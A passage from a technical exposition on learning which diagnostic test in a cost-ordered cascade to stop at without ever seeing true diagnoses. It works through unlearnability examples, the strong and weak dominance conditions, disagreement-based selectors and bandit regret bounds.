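For any algorithm, let m be the expected number of patients, out of n, for whom it stops at test 1. The signals are the same in both worlds, so m is too. The algorithm's expected regret is 0.1m in world A and 0.1(n − m) in world B. These add up to 0.1n, so at least one must be 0.05n or more. For 10,000 patients, that is a regret of at least 500, equivalent to 500 additional wrong results. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an expected regret of exactly 500 in both worlds, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower expected regret in both.

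The assumption about the order of the tests doesn't help here, since test 2 is more accurate in both worlds. Knowing how common the disease is wouldn't help either, because with the numbers in the first table, 350 of the 1,000 patients are ill in both worlds.

### Where observability fails

Global observability requires that some combination of the signals equal the difference between two actions' losses for every outcome. An outcome in the cascade consists of the label and all the tests' outputs. Suppose test 1 is positive and test 2 is negative in two outcomes, but the patient is healthy in one and ill in the other. Every action produces the same signal under both outcomes, so any combination of signals has the same value for both. But the loss of test 1 minus the loss of test 2 is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the healthy patient and −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 for the ill one, so no combination can equal the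 difference in both cases.

Worlds A and B follow the general construction for games that fail the test. To get from A to B, we change the diagnosis of 50 patients in each of the last two rows of the first table. This change is in a hidden direction because it leaves every signal as frequent as before. Halfway between the two worlds, test 2 is right in five sixths of the disagreements and the two tests are equally good, so the midpoint lies on the border between their cells.

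The general theorem requires every distribution of outcomes to be possible, but assuming that error rates fall along the cascade rules some out. Error rates fall along the cascade in both World A and World B, so the smaller class of distributions that remains is unlearnable too.

There is a trivial exception. If test 2 costs at least 1 more than test 1, it can't pay for itself even if it corrects a mistake on every patient. Test 1 is then optimal in every world, and a learner that always stops there has zero regret. (For two tests known to be in order of accuracy, an extra cost of zero is another exception, because test 2 is then always at least as good.)

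This exception is the only one when there are more than two tests and no assumption about their order. Let d be the extra cost of test 2 over test 1. If d is at least 1, every later test also costs at least 1 more than test 1, so test 1 is always optimal. If d is less than 1, suppose that tests 2 to K always agree with one another and always disagree with test 1. The outputs are then the same whether test 1 is always right or always wrong. If it is always right, stopping at any other test adds at least 1 + d to the loss. If it is always wrong, stopping at test 1 adds 1 − d compared with stopping at test 2, which is the best choice. Whatever the learner does, each round adds at least 1 − d to the sum of its regrets in the two cases, so the unrestricted problem is unlearnable whenever d is less than 1.

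Information about individual patients, such as their age or symptoms, changes this only if the true diagnosis is revealed for some of them. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) considers a learner that faces different kinds of rounds, all governed by the same unknown parameter. The learner can have regret of order n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even if some kinds of round reveal nothing, provided that other kinds supply the missing comparisons. In the clinic's problem, no kind of patient reveals a diagnosis, so the clinic cannot use one kind to compare the tests for another.

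### Selectors

A learner with unlimited feedback would know the feedback distribution exactly but would still have to choose a test. A selector is a rule that takes a feedback distribution and the known costs and returns one test. It is sound on a class of instances if the test it returns is optimal in every instance of the class. No selector is sound on a class that contains both world A and world B. The two worlds have the same feedback distribution, so the selector has to return the same test for both, and that test is suboptimal in one of them.

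Proposition 1 in the 2016 paper by Hanawal and colleagues gives the existence of a sound selector as the criterion for learnability. We can prove without further conditions that every learnable class has one, by turning an algorithm with sublinear regret on every instance of the class into a selector. To construct the selector, fix the costs and a feedback distribution that occurs in the class.

1. **The algorithm behaves alike in all matching instances.** Its choices depend on the costs, the outputs it sees and its own random numbers. In every instance with this feedback distribution, it therefore stops at each test equally often on average.
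2. **Some test keeps coming up.** For every n, at least one of the K tests accounts for at least 1/K of the first n rounds, on average. As the number of tests is finite, one particular test i must do so for infinitely many values of n. Let the selector return this test.
3. **That test is optimal in all of them.** Take any instance in the class with this feedback distribution, and let g be the amount by which the expected loss of test i exceeds that of the best test. For infinitely many values of n, the algorithm's regret is at least gn/K. Since its regret is sublinear, g must be zero.

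Doing the same for every feedback distribution in the class gives a sound selector. The argument doesn't use how fast the algorithm learns, so it doesn't require uniform learnability.

In the other direction, a learner with a sound selector could run all the tests on a small and shrinking share of patients, estimate the feedback distribution, and apply the selector to the estimate. But the estimate is never exact, and the selector may return a different test for a slightly different distribution. This direction therefore needs a regularity condition to ensure that a good enough estimate leads to an optimal test.

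Under this criterion, whether a sound selector exists depends on what the learner can assume. With two tests, one exists if the learner knows q, whatever its value. For example, if test 2 is right in 90% of disagreements, it lowers the error rate by 0.8p, and the learner only has to compare this reduction with the test's extra cost. At a disagreement rate of p = 0.3, the reduction is 0.24, so test 2 is worth using if it costs 0.2 more.

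### Estimating accuracy without labels

The result is consistent with the established practice in medical statistics of estimating the accuracy of tests without knowing who is ill, because that practice relies on an additional assumption. Researchers use latent class models, which treat the true condition as an unobserved variable and infer it from the pattern of test results.

The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a person is ill, one test's result gives no further information about another's. With two tests, this assumption is not enough. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* counts three independent equations and five unknowns: the share of people infected, and each test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative).

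With so few equations, the clinic can't tell whether to pay for test 2 even if it assumes conditional independence. The assumption rules out world B but allows world A, because a test that always equals the diagnosis has only one possible result among the ill and one among the healthy. It also allows a third world, in which 35% of patients are ill and both tests, independently of each other, detect about 73% of the ill and clear about 85% of the healthy. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same four patterns as before, with 200, 500, 150 and 150 patients per 1,000. Both tests are wrong for about 19% of patients in this world, so the more expensive test 2 has no advantage and test 1 is better by 0.2.

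With a third test, there are seven equations and seven unknowns. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, used three tests for this reason, as it had only one population. The researchers considered the tests conditionally independent because each has a different target, although two of the three detect antibodies. A study of this kind also needs some reason to believe the tests are better than guessing. If we swap every true diagnosis for its opposite, the tests stay conditionally independent and their results stay the same, but every error rate γ becomes 1 − γ.

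When the assumption is false, the estimates can be wrong no matter how many patients are tested. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the assumption may often fail, because different tests measure the same biomarker or because every test is better at detecting severe cases. Both problems are likely in a cascade. The clinic's third diabetes test also uses the first two tests' measurements, so a misleading measurement can cause all three to make the same mistake.

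Machine-learning researchers have also relied on assumptions to do without labels. Verma reviews methods by Platanios and co-authors that estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from how often they agree on unlabelled data, and notes that most work of this kind assumes either that the classifiers' outputs are independent given the true label or that the distribution of labels is known. Other methods estimate the skill of paid online workers from their answers, but they treat all workers as equally expensive, so they don't have to weigh accuracy against cost.

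We could also use the confidence that a classifier reports with its answer. This adds to the feedback, but the selector criterion applies to any feedback that does not depend on the label. Confidence helps only if we assume a relation between confidence and correctness, and that relation can fail. *Fast Wireless Foundation Models with Early-Exits* (2026) studies neural networks that can save computation by answering from an intermediate layer. The researchers tried to choose the best stopping layer without labels, using either average confidence or entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers. Neither reliably tracked correctness. Twenty labelled examples per class were enough to pick the best layer consistently.

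The service that chooses between a weak and a strong language model can learn because Balagopalan and colleagues assume the strong model is correct. This is world A, where q is 1 and the weak model's error rate equals the rate at which the two models disagree. The service can estimate that rate by querying both models. If the strong model is sometimes wrong where the weak one is right, the disagreement rate overstates the gain from using the strong model. In world B, the service would estimate the gain at 0.3 when the true gain is 0.1, and would keep paying 0.2 for the strong model.

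## Strong dominance

A clinic can work out whether the later of two tests is worth its price if it knows how often that test is right when the two disagree. The simplest assumption is that the later test is right in every disagreement. Hanawal and colleagues define a condition called strong dominance, which is equivalent to this assumption when labels are yes or no.

An instance satisfies **strong dominance** if, with probability 1,

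Y^i = Y for some test i implies Y^j = Y for every later test j.

The condition must hold for every patient, not just on average. World A satisfies it because test 2 is always right there. World B does not, because test 1 is right and test 2 is wrong for 100 of the 1,000 patients, even though test 2 is more accurate overall in that world too.

Under strong dominance, if one test in the cascade is right about a patient, every later test is right about that patient too. The condition doesn't require any test to be good, since all of them can be wrong about the same patient. The patients a test gets wrong include all those the next test gets wrong, so error rates can never rise along the cascade, which Hanawal and colleagues otherwise have to assume separately.

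### Disagreement as a measure of accuracy

Take two tests, i and a later test j. With yes-or-no labels, their outputs differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong:

p_ij = P(i wrong, j right) + P(i right, j wrong).

The patients for whom both tests are wrong count towards both error rates, so they cancel when we subtract:

γ_i − γ_j = P(i wrong, j right) − P(i right, j wrong).

Taking the second line from the first and rearranging gives

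γ_i − γ_j = p_ij − 2·P(test i right, test j wrong).

This identity holds in every cascade with yes-or-no labels, with or without strong dominance. In world B it gives 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, the true difference in accuracy. The identity is the earlier formula p(2q − 1) rewritten, since test 1 is right and test 2 is wrong with probability p(1 − q).

Under strong dominance the last term is zero, which leaves

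γ_i − γ_j = p_ij.

The clinic cannot observe the gain in accuracy on the left side, but it can estimate the right side by counting how often the two tests disagree. Test j is worth using over test i if the probability that they disagree exceeds the extra cost, C_j − C_i.

The clinic cannot learn the error rates themselves. In world A they are 0.3 and 0. If the 700 patients on whom the tests agree all had the opposite diagnosis, the error rates would be 1 and 0.7, but strong dominance would still hold and the clinic would see the same results. The difference between the rates is 0.3 in both cases, and the clinic's choice depends only on that difference.

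The identity also shows how much harm a few exceptions do. If test 1 is right and test 2 wrong for 1% of patients, the disagreement probability overstates the gain by 0.02. A clinic that relies on this probability will pick the wrong test only if the two tests' expected losses differ by less than 0.02. If it does pick the wrong test, it will keep doing so, and its regret will grow linearly, but by less than 0.02 per patient.

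### A bandit with side observations

Because γ_i = γ_1 − p_1i under strong dominance, we can write the expected loss of stopping at test i as

C_i + γ_i = γ_1 + (C_i − p_1i).

The clinic doesn't know γ_1, but γ_1 is the same whichever test it chooses, so it cancels in the regret. The clinic can give each test a substitute loss equal to the cumulative cost C_i, minus 1 if the test's output differs from that of test 1. Each test's expected substitute loss is lower than its true expected loss by γ_1, so the best test and all the gaps stay the same.

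Verma and colleagues simulate three tests with error rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, and in one case the costs are 0, 0.15 and 0.35. The quantities below assume that strong dominance holds exactly and that these costs are cumulative.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Error rate (hidden) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss (hidden) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
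| Disagreement with test 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average substitute loss | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

Test 2 is best by 0.15 in both the third row and the last one.

A clinic that stops at test k sees the first k outputs, so it can compute the substitute losses of tests 1 to k for that patient. In an ordinary bandit problem, it would see only the loss of test k. This richer version is called a bandit with side observations, and its feedback graph has an arrow from each test to itself and to every earlier test. Wu, Szepesvári and György (2015) analysed a general model of this type in *Online Learning with Gaussian Payoffs and Side Observations*. In their model, each action gives a noisy observation of every other action's payoff, and the noise level depends on the pair. Infinite noise means that one action reveals nothing about the other.

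The choice of test 1 for the comparison matters because it is the only test whose output the clinic sees for every patient. We could also write γ_i as γ_K + p_iK, comparing each test with the last one, and the gaps would still be correct, but the clinic would have to run all K tests to observe any of these comparisons. With three or more tests, the feedback graph would then be only weakly observable, and an algorithm that used only these comparisons could not guarantee regret better than n^(2/3).

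### The algorithm

To prove that the class of strongly dominant instances is learnable, Hanawal and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Wu and colleagues and present it as their Algorithm 1. It is built around an exploration plan. To be confident that a test is worse than the best one, the clinic needs a number of observations of it proportional to log n divided by the square of its gap. If the clinic knew the gaps, it could compute the cheapest way to collect them. It would choose numbers c_1 to c_K, none of them negative, that minimise

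Σ_i c_i · (gap of test i)

subject to the following condition for every test j except the best:

c_j + c_(j+1) + … + c_K ≥ 2σ²/(gap of test j)².

Here σ² is the variance of an observation, and c_i log n is the number of times the clinic should stop at test i. The left side of the condition adds up all the choices that reveal test j. The best test needs as many observations as its closest rival, but stopping at the best test adds nothing to the regret. Since the clinic doesn't know the gaps, the algorithm uses its current estimates of them and recomputes the plan as those estimates change.

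In a cascade, the steps are these.

1. **Start.** Run all K tests on the first patient, which gives one observation of each test.
2. **Estimate.** Before each later patient t, average the substitute losses seen so far, estimate the gaps, and compute the plan that would be cheapest if these estimates were correct.
3. **Use the best test if the plan is complete.** The plan is complete if the choices made so far, divided by 4α log t, satisfy all its conditions, where α is a constant above 2. In that case, stop at the test with the lowest estimated loss.
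4. **Otherwise, look for a neglected test.** Let m be the number of earlier patients for whom the plan was incomplete. If some test has fewer than β(m)/K observations, run all K tests. The function β grows more slowly than m, for example as √m/2.
5. **Otherwise, follow the plan.** Stop at a test that the algorithm has chosen fewer times than the plan requires.

In the original version, step 4 is to choose an action that reveals the least-observed action. Running the last test in a cascade requires running all the others first, so the last test never has more observations than any other. The algorithm can therefore run the whole cascade at this step.

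Step 4 protects against misleading early observations. If the first few patients make test 3 look far worse than it is, the estimated gap is too large, the plan requires too few observations of test 3, and the algorithm might stop exploring before it has corrected the mistake. The forced observations improve the estimates, which improves the plan. Because β grows more slowly than m, forced observations make up a shrinking share of all exploration.

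Wu and colleagues prove that, on a fixed instance with a single best test, the algorithm's regret grows like log n, with a leading term at most 4α times the regret of the lowest-regret plan. They also give a lower bound for any algorithm whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than every positive power of n. On any instance with a single best test, such an algorithm's regret must eventually be at least that of the lowest-regret plan.

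In the example with three tests, the clinic observes test 1 whenever it uses test 2, the best one, so the plan's only regret comes from trying test 3. With σ² = 1/4, the largest variance a yes-or-no value can have, the plan requires about 22 log n uses of test 3. After a million patients, that is about 307 uses at an extra loss of 0.15 each, or a regret of about 46. The algorithm's guarantee is roughly 370, a little over eight times as large, plus terms that grow more slowly.

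In general, too, only exploring the tests after the best one adds regret. If the last test is the best, the clinic sees every output while making the right choice, so the optimal exploration plan adds no regret.

Wu and colleagues prove these results for independent Gaussian observations. In the clinic, each observation is whether a test disagrees with test 1, which is a yes-or-no event. These events are dependent, because under strong dominance test 3 must disagree with test 1 about a patient whenever test 2 does. The lower bound therefore doesn't carry over directly, but Verma and colleagues later proved that the logarithmic rate holds for the cascade, using a different algorithm. Their bound is of the order of the sum, over all tests after the best one, of log n divided by the test's gap.

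### One bound for all instances

Bounds of this type become useless when the gap Δ is very small, because (log n)/Δ grows without limit as Δ shrinks. But a test that is worse by Δ adds at most nΔ to the regret, and the smaller of (log n)/Δ and nΔ is never more than √(n log n). This gives a bound of order √n, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the gap.

Verma and colleagues show that, with the usual settings, their algorithm's regret after n patients is at most 4√(Kn log n) on any strongly dominant instance with K tests. For three tests, this bound is about 2,100 after 10,000 patients and about 25,800 after a million, or 0.026 per patient. The class is therefore uniformly learnable as well as learnable.

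Wu and colleagues prove a uniform √n bound for a second algorithm, but not for the one that Hanawal and colleagues adapted. The second algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each action and, as far as the feedback allows, explores only actions that could still be the best. Its regret is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, in every strongly observable graph. In 2015 they had no algorithm that matched both kinds of lower bound at once.

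The correlation between the clinic's observations doesn't worsen the uniform rate, because Alon and colleagues prove their √n bound for arbitrary sequences of losses. Their algorithm, Exp3.G, gives each action a weight and chooses at random according to the weights, with a little extra exploration. When it observes an action's loss, it divides the loss by the probability of observing it and reduces the action's weight according to the result. In the cascade, that probability is the chance of stopping at that test or a later one. To apply the algorithm, the clinic first drops any test that costs at least 1 more than test 1, since the test's benefit can't exceed the extra cost. The remaining substitute losses span a range of at most 2, so the clinic can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

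The bound depends on the independence number of the graph, the size of the largest set of actions with no arrow between any two of them. In an ordinary bandit problem with K actions, this number is K and the regret is of order √(Kn). In the cascade, there is an arrow between every two tests, so the independence number is 1 and Exp3.G has regret of order √n · log(Kn), which is almost the same for 100 tests as for three.

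### The outcomes that strong dominance removes

A shorter argument using the finite game gives the same rate. Strong dominance makes most of the game's 2^(K+1) outcomes impossible in a long cascade. Each remaining outcome is determined by the label and the first correct test, if any, so there are 2(K + 1) of them. With ten tests, 22 of the 2,048 outcomes remain.

With two tests, strong dominance removes two of the eight outcomes:

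| Test 1 | Test 2 | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | possible | possible |
| negative | negative | possible | possible |
| positive | negative | removed | possible |
| negative | positive | possible | removed |

The last two rows made the unrestricted game fail the observability test. Now each has only one possible diagnosis, the one given by test 2. In the first two rows the diagnosis is still unknown, but it affects both losses equally.

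For any two tests i < j and any remaining outcome, the loss of test i minus the loss of test j is therefore

C_i − C_j + (1 if their outputs differ, 0 if not).

A clinic that stops at test j sees both outputs and can calculate this. The later test's signal is therefore enough to compare any two tests, neighbours or not, so the game is locally observable.

Every distribution over the remaining outcomes satisfies strong dominance, so the classification theorem applies in full. The best possible worst-case regret is of order √n, unless the costs make one test the best choice in every instance. For fixed costs, this rate holds without an extra logarithmic factor. The 2018 theorem by Lattimore and Szepesvári allowed for one, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed it for all locally observable games. Under strong dominance, hiding the diagnosis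 doesn't change the rate. If the clinic learned after each patient whether the test it stopped at had been right, it would have an ordinary bandit problem, where the rate is also √n.

For this rate, the condition has to hold between all pairs of tests. Suppose there are three tests and we assume only that the last one is always right. The clinic can find out which of the first two is better by running the third, so the game is globally observable. But when the first two disagree, the clinic can't tell from their outputs which is right. With cumulative costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, those two tests are neighbours, because at error rates of 0.3 and 0.2 they are equally good and both better than test 3. The clinic then has to pay for test 3 just to compare them, and the rate is n^(2/3).

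With three or more tests, the clinic can also check some consequences of strong dominance. A patient's outputs can switch at most once, from the wrong answer to the right one, so the pattern "positive, negative, positive" should never occur. The disagreement probabilities must therefore satisfy p_13 = p_12 + p_23, as in the example with three tests, where 0.35 = 0.30 + 0.05. If the clinic finds that p_13 is smaller than the sum, strong dominance is false.

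The check can refute strong dominance but can't confirm it. Results that pass may still come from a world where the earlier test is right in most disagreements. With two tests, all four patterns of outputs remain possible, so there is nothing to check. World B violates strong dominance and produces the same results as world A.

### Three labels

The definition of strong dominance makes sense for any number of labels, such as when tests must distinguish several diseases. Hanawal et al. and Verma et al. state their results for yes-or-no labels, and this restriction is essential.

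Suppose there are three possible diagnoses and two tests that always give different ones. Test 2 costs 0.5 more than test 1. Consider two worlds in which each test gives the same outputs. In the first world, test 2 is always right, while in the second, both tests are always wrong because the true diagnosis is the one neither gives.

| | Diagnosis matches test 2 | Diagnosis is the third one |
|---|---|---|
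| Error rate of test 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate of test 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected loss at test 1, excluding C_1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss at test 2, excluding C_1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Strong dominance holds in both worlds because it restricts test 2 only when test 1 is right, and test 1 is never right. Both worlds also give the same feedback, but the best choice is test 2 in the first and test 1 in the second, by a margin of 0.5 in each. No selector can therefore be sound on both. For any algorithm the clinic uses, the expected regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.5n, so at least one is 0.25n or more.

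The example doesn't depend on its extreme numbers. Suppose the tests agree and are right for 70% of patients, they differ for the other 30%, and test 2 costs 0.2 more. If test 2 is right whenever they differ, it is better, with an expected loss of 0.2 against 0.3 for test 1. If neither test is right when they differ, test 1 is better, with an expected loss of 0.3 against 0.5 for test 2. Requiring test 2 to be strictly more accurate doesn't change this. If it is right for a tenth of the disagreements in the second case, its expected loss falls only to 0.47, so test 1 is still better.

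The derivation of the identity shows what goes wrong. With more than two labels, two tests can both be wrong and still differ, and these patients count as disagreements without contributing to the difference in accuracy. The full identity is

γ_i − γ_j = p_ij − 2·P(i right, j wrong) − P(both wrong, outputs differ).

Strong dominance makes the second term on the right zero but leaves the third. The disagreement probability is then only an upper limit on the gain from the later test, and the clinic cannot tell how far the true gain falls below it.

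We can repair the condition by requiring the later test to be right whenever two tests disagree. With two labels, this is the same as strong dominance. With more labels it is stronger, because it also rules out two tests giving different wrong answers. Both unwanted terms then disappear, and the reduction to a bandit problem works as before. The service with a weak and an always-correct strong language model satisfies this stricter condition, however many answers a query could have.

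## Weak dominance

A clinic that relies on strong dominance overestimates the gain from a later test if that test is sometimes wrong where the earlier one is right. The overestimate does harm only if it changes the clinic's decision. Hanawal and colleagues' second condition, weak dominance, allows such mistakes by the later test as long as they don't change the decision.

### The absolute value

If test i is optimal, no later test j gains more in accuracy than it adds in cost:

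C_j − C_i ≥ γ_i − γ_j for every j after i.

(An optimal test must also be worth its extra cost over every earlier test. Without that second half, the last test would always count as optimal, since no test comes after it.)

An instance satisfies **weak dominance** if its optimal test i meets a stricter requirement:

C_j − C_i ≥ p_ij for every j after i.

To compare the two right-hand sides, give each patient a score. The score is +1 if test i is wrong and test j is right, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Then

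γ_i − γ_j = E[score], and with yes-or-no labels p_ij = E[|score|].

The only difference is the absolute value inside the expectation. In world B, 200 of the 1,000 patients score +1 and 100 score −1. The average score, 0.1, is the true gain from test 2, and the average absolute score, 0.3, is the disagreement probability.

Weak dominance therefore means that the optimal test would remain optimal against every later test even if the later test were right whenever the two disagreed. This excludes World B, where test 1 is optimal and test 2 costs only 0.2 more. World A is still allowed, because test 2 is optimal there and no test follows it, so the problem no longer includes both of the worlds that no algorithm could tell apart.

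We can also state the condition in terms of the later test's mistakes. With yes-or-no labels, the disagreement probability exceeds the true gain by twice the probability that test i is right and test j is wrong. Weak dominance is therefore the same as

P(test i right, test j wrong) ≤ ½ · (gap of test j).

Strong dominance requires the left side to be zero. Weak dominance allows the later test to make more of these mistakes when it is a worse choice. In world B the gap is 0.1, so the limit is 0.05. The actual probability is 0.1, which is above the limit.

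Weak dominance depends on prices through the gap, so the same tests can satisfy it at one set of prices and violate it at another. Hanawal and colleagues informally describe the condition as meaning that a later test is likely to be right whenever an earlier one is. This description omits prices and can be wrong. Suppose two tests have error rates of 0.50 and 0.45 and make their mistakes independently, and test 2 costs 0.01 more. Weak dominance holds because test 2 is optimal and comes last, but test 2 is wrong for 45% of the patients for whom test 1 is right.

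### Two published versions

The literature contains two definitions, which differ in the inequality and in which test counts as optimal when several tie.

| | Hanawal and colleagues | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of each later test | At least the disagreement probability | More than the disagreement probability |
| Ratio ρ | ρ ≥ 1 | ρ > 1 |
| Optimal test in a tie | The first | The last |

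The ratio in the table is

ρ = the smallest value of (C_j − C_i) / p_ij over all tests j after the optimal test i.

Verma and colleagues also use a difference, the margin

ξ = the smallest value of C_j − C_i − p_ij over the same tests.

The ratio is above 1 exactly when the margin is above 0. (If two tests never disagree, the ratio is infinite. The last-test rule guarantees that the later one then costs more, since otherwise it would have won the tie.)

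The margin is more useful than the ratio for a clinic that has to estimate disagreement from data. Suppose that in one clinic a later test costs 0.4 more than the optimal test and disagrees with it for 20% of patients, while in another clinic the figures are 0.002 and 0.1%. The ratio is 2 in both, but the margins are 0.2 and 0.001. Estimating disagreement to within a margin ξ takes about 1/ξ² patients, so, ignoring constants, the first clinic needs about 25 patients and the second about a million.

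Verma and colleagues present the strict inequality as correcting an oversight, because they hold that allowing ρ = 1 can make the class unlearnable. They also changed the tie-breaking rule, so their class is not simply the earlier one with some instances removed.

- If test 2 costs exactly 0.3 more and gains 0.1 in accuracy, test 1 is better by 0.2. The instance satisfies the 2016 version, with ρ = 1, and fails the 2019 version.
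- If test 2 costs 0.2 more and gains exactly 0.2, the tests tie. Under the 2016 rule test 1 is the optimal one, and the instance fails because 0.2 is less than 0.3. Under the 2019 rule test 2 is the optimal one, and the instance passes because no test comes after it.

Neither class contains the other.

### A selector that uses only disagreement

Weak dominance leads directly to a rule for choosing a test, and the simplest form of this rule is in Verma's thesis. A test qualifies if, for every later test, the later test's extra cost is greater than the disagreement between the two. The last test always qualifies because no tests come after it. The rule is to choose the first test that qualifies.

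A clinic that knows the disagreement probabilities and the prices can apply this rule without knowing any error rate. To prove that the rule is sound, we need one inequality:

γ_i − γ_j ≤ p_ij.

It holds because the gain from test j is at most the share of patients for whom i is wrong and j is right, and the two outputs differ for all of those patients. The proof for the strict version takes four steps.

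1. The optimal test qualifies. If it is the last test, it does so automatically, and otherwise weak dominance is exactly the requirement.
2. Suppose that some earlier test i also qualifies. Write i* for the optimal test. Since i* comes after i, its extra cost C_i* − C_i is greater than their disagreement probability.
3. By the inequality, that probability is at least γ_i − γ_i*. So C_i* − C_i > γ_i − γ_i*, and rearranging gives C_i + γ_i < C_i* + γ_i*. Test i would then have a smaller expected loss than the optimal test, which is impossible.
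4. No earlier test qualifies, so the first test that does is the optimal one.

The proof also works for the 2016 version with "at least" in place of "greater than" throughout. Step 3 then shows only that test i does as well as the optimal test. That is still a contradiction, because under the 2016 rule the optimal test is the first of the tied tests, and i comes before it.

Part of the argument holds even when weak dominance is false. By steps 2 and 3, any test that qualifies is better than every test after it, whatever the instance. The selector therefore never stops too early, and the only mistake it may make is to send patients on to a test that isn't worth its price.

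The selector needs the disagreement probability of every pair of tests. Comparing each test only with test 1 was enough under strong dominance, but it can fail here. In one example, three tests all agree on 55% of patients. Each test disagrees with the other two on a separate 15%, so every pair disagrees on 30%. Test 3 is always right, and the cumulative costs for tests 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

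| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cost minus disagreement with test 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Under strong dominance, a clinic would minimise the quantity in the last row, which is smallest for test 2, the worst of the three. The weak-dominance selector rejects tests 1 and 2 and correctly returns test 3, because moving on from either of the first two costs less than its 0.3 disagreement with a later test.

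If the prices double to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the selector still returns test 3. Test 3 now costs 0.4 more than test 1 but disagrees with it on only 30% of patients, so it can't be worth using. The clinic can conclude without seeing any diagnoses that weak dominance is false at these prices.

The original selector of Hanawal and colleagues includes this check. It also requires the chosen test's extra cost over each earlier test to be less than the disagreement between the two tests, and it is undefined if no test meets both requirements. The selector in the 2019 paper by Verma and colleagues has both requirements too. When weak dominance holds, the second requirement is redundant. With only two tests, the check can never fail, so a clinic with two tests cannot use its results to refute weak dominance.

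A real clinic has only estimates of the disagreement probabilities, but under the strict version the selector still works once those estimates are accurate enough. The optimal test qualifies once every estimate is within ξ of the truth. If an earlier test has a gap of g, its probability of disagreeing with the optimal test exceeds their difference in cost by at least g, so it fails to qualify once the estimates are also within g of the truth. Both ξ and g are positive and fixed for a given instance, so the clinic will eventually reach that precision. This gives a sound selector the regularity it needs before a learner can use it.

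### More labels, and tests in any order

The soundness proof doesn't require yes-or-no labels, because if one test is right and the other is wrong, their outputs differ however many diagnoses there are. With more than two diagnoses, the disagreement probability also includes patients for whom both tests are wrong in different ways. This makes the condition harder to satisfy, but the selector is still sound wherever the condition holds.

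The proof also does not assume that error rates fall along the cascade. Hanawal and colleagues make that assumption, but Verma shows that the same strict condition makes the problem learnable without it. He first notes that the order of the error rates can matter only for tests after the optimal one. An earlier test costs no more than the optimal test but is no better overall, so its error rate must be at least as high. A later test may be less accurate than the optimal one, but then the clinic has even less reason to pay for it.

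Weak dominance replaces the earlier assumption about order in ruling out a population with every diagnosis reversed. Suppose two tests disagree on 30% of patients, test 2 costs 0.2 more, and test 2 is always right. In the reversed population, test 1 is optimal, and weak dominance fails because 0.2 is less than the disagreement rate of 0.3. If test 2 cost 0.4 more, both populations would satisfy weak dominance, but test 1 would be the right choice in both.

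Hanawal and colleagues also sketch an extension from a single sequence of tests to trees, in which the clinic starts with one test and then follows one of several branches.

### How it relates to strong dominance

With yes-or-no labels, every strongly dominant instance is also weakly dominant. Under strong dominance, the disagreement probability equals the gain in accuracy, so weak dominance requires the same thing as optimality, which the optimal test satisfies by definition.

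Strong dominance implies weak dominance in both published versions, but each version needs its own tie-breaking rule. Suppose an instance is strongly dominant, and test 2 gains 0.3 but costs 0.3 more than test 1. The tests tie, and the extra cost equals the disagreement. In the 2016 version, test 1 is optimal and the weak dominance condition allows equality. The 2019 version requires a strict inequality, but test 2 is optimal, so there is no later test to compare. If the inequality were strict and test 1 were optimal, this instance would satisfy strong dominance but violate weak dominance.

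With three or more labels, strong dominance no longer implies weak dominance. The earlier example of two tests that always give different, wrong diagnoses satisfies strong dominance. But it violates weak dominance, because test 1 is optimal and test 2 costs only 0.5 more, even though the tests always disagree.

Weak dominance also holds whenever the last test is optimal, because the condition restricts only the tests that come after the optimal one. If a clinic's final test is optimal because it is cheap relative to its accuracy, the condition holds however the tests' mistakes are related. The clinic can't tell that the condition holds for this reason, because it doesn't know which test is optimal.

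### When the condition fails

For two tests, weak dominance fails when the price of test 2 is between the true gain in accuracy and the probability that the tests disagree. Test 2 is optimal below this range, and above it the clinic can tell that test 2 isn't worth the price. With the test results and diagnoses of world B, the gain is 0.1 and the disagreement probability is 0.3.

| Extra cost of test 2 | Better test | Weak dominance | Selector returns | Loss per patient from the choice |
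|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | holds | 2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | fails | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 1 | fails | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | 1 | holds | 1 | 0 |

The selector does worst when the price of test 2 is just below 0.3, the point above which the condition holds again. As the price rises toward 0.3, the clinic keeps buying the test and wastes more on each patient. Once the price passes 0.3, the waste drops straight to zero. Under strong dominance, there is no range of prices in which the clinic wastes money this way.

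Verma's thesis contains a numerical example with three tests and simulated patients. In his fifth problem instance, the figures are as follows. (The expected losses are the sums of the first two rows.)

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.3937 | 0.2899 | 0.1358 |
| Cumulative cost | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Expected loss | 0.4937 | 0.4899 | 0.5458 |

Test 2 is optimal, though only slightly better than test 1. Moving on to test 3 adds 0.21 to the cost but gains only 0.154 in accuracy, so it isn't worthwhile. Verma marks weak dominance as failing here. Since test 3 is the only test after the optimal one, this means its disagreement with test 2 must be at least 0.21.

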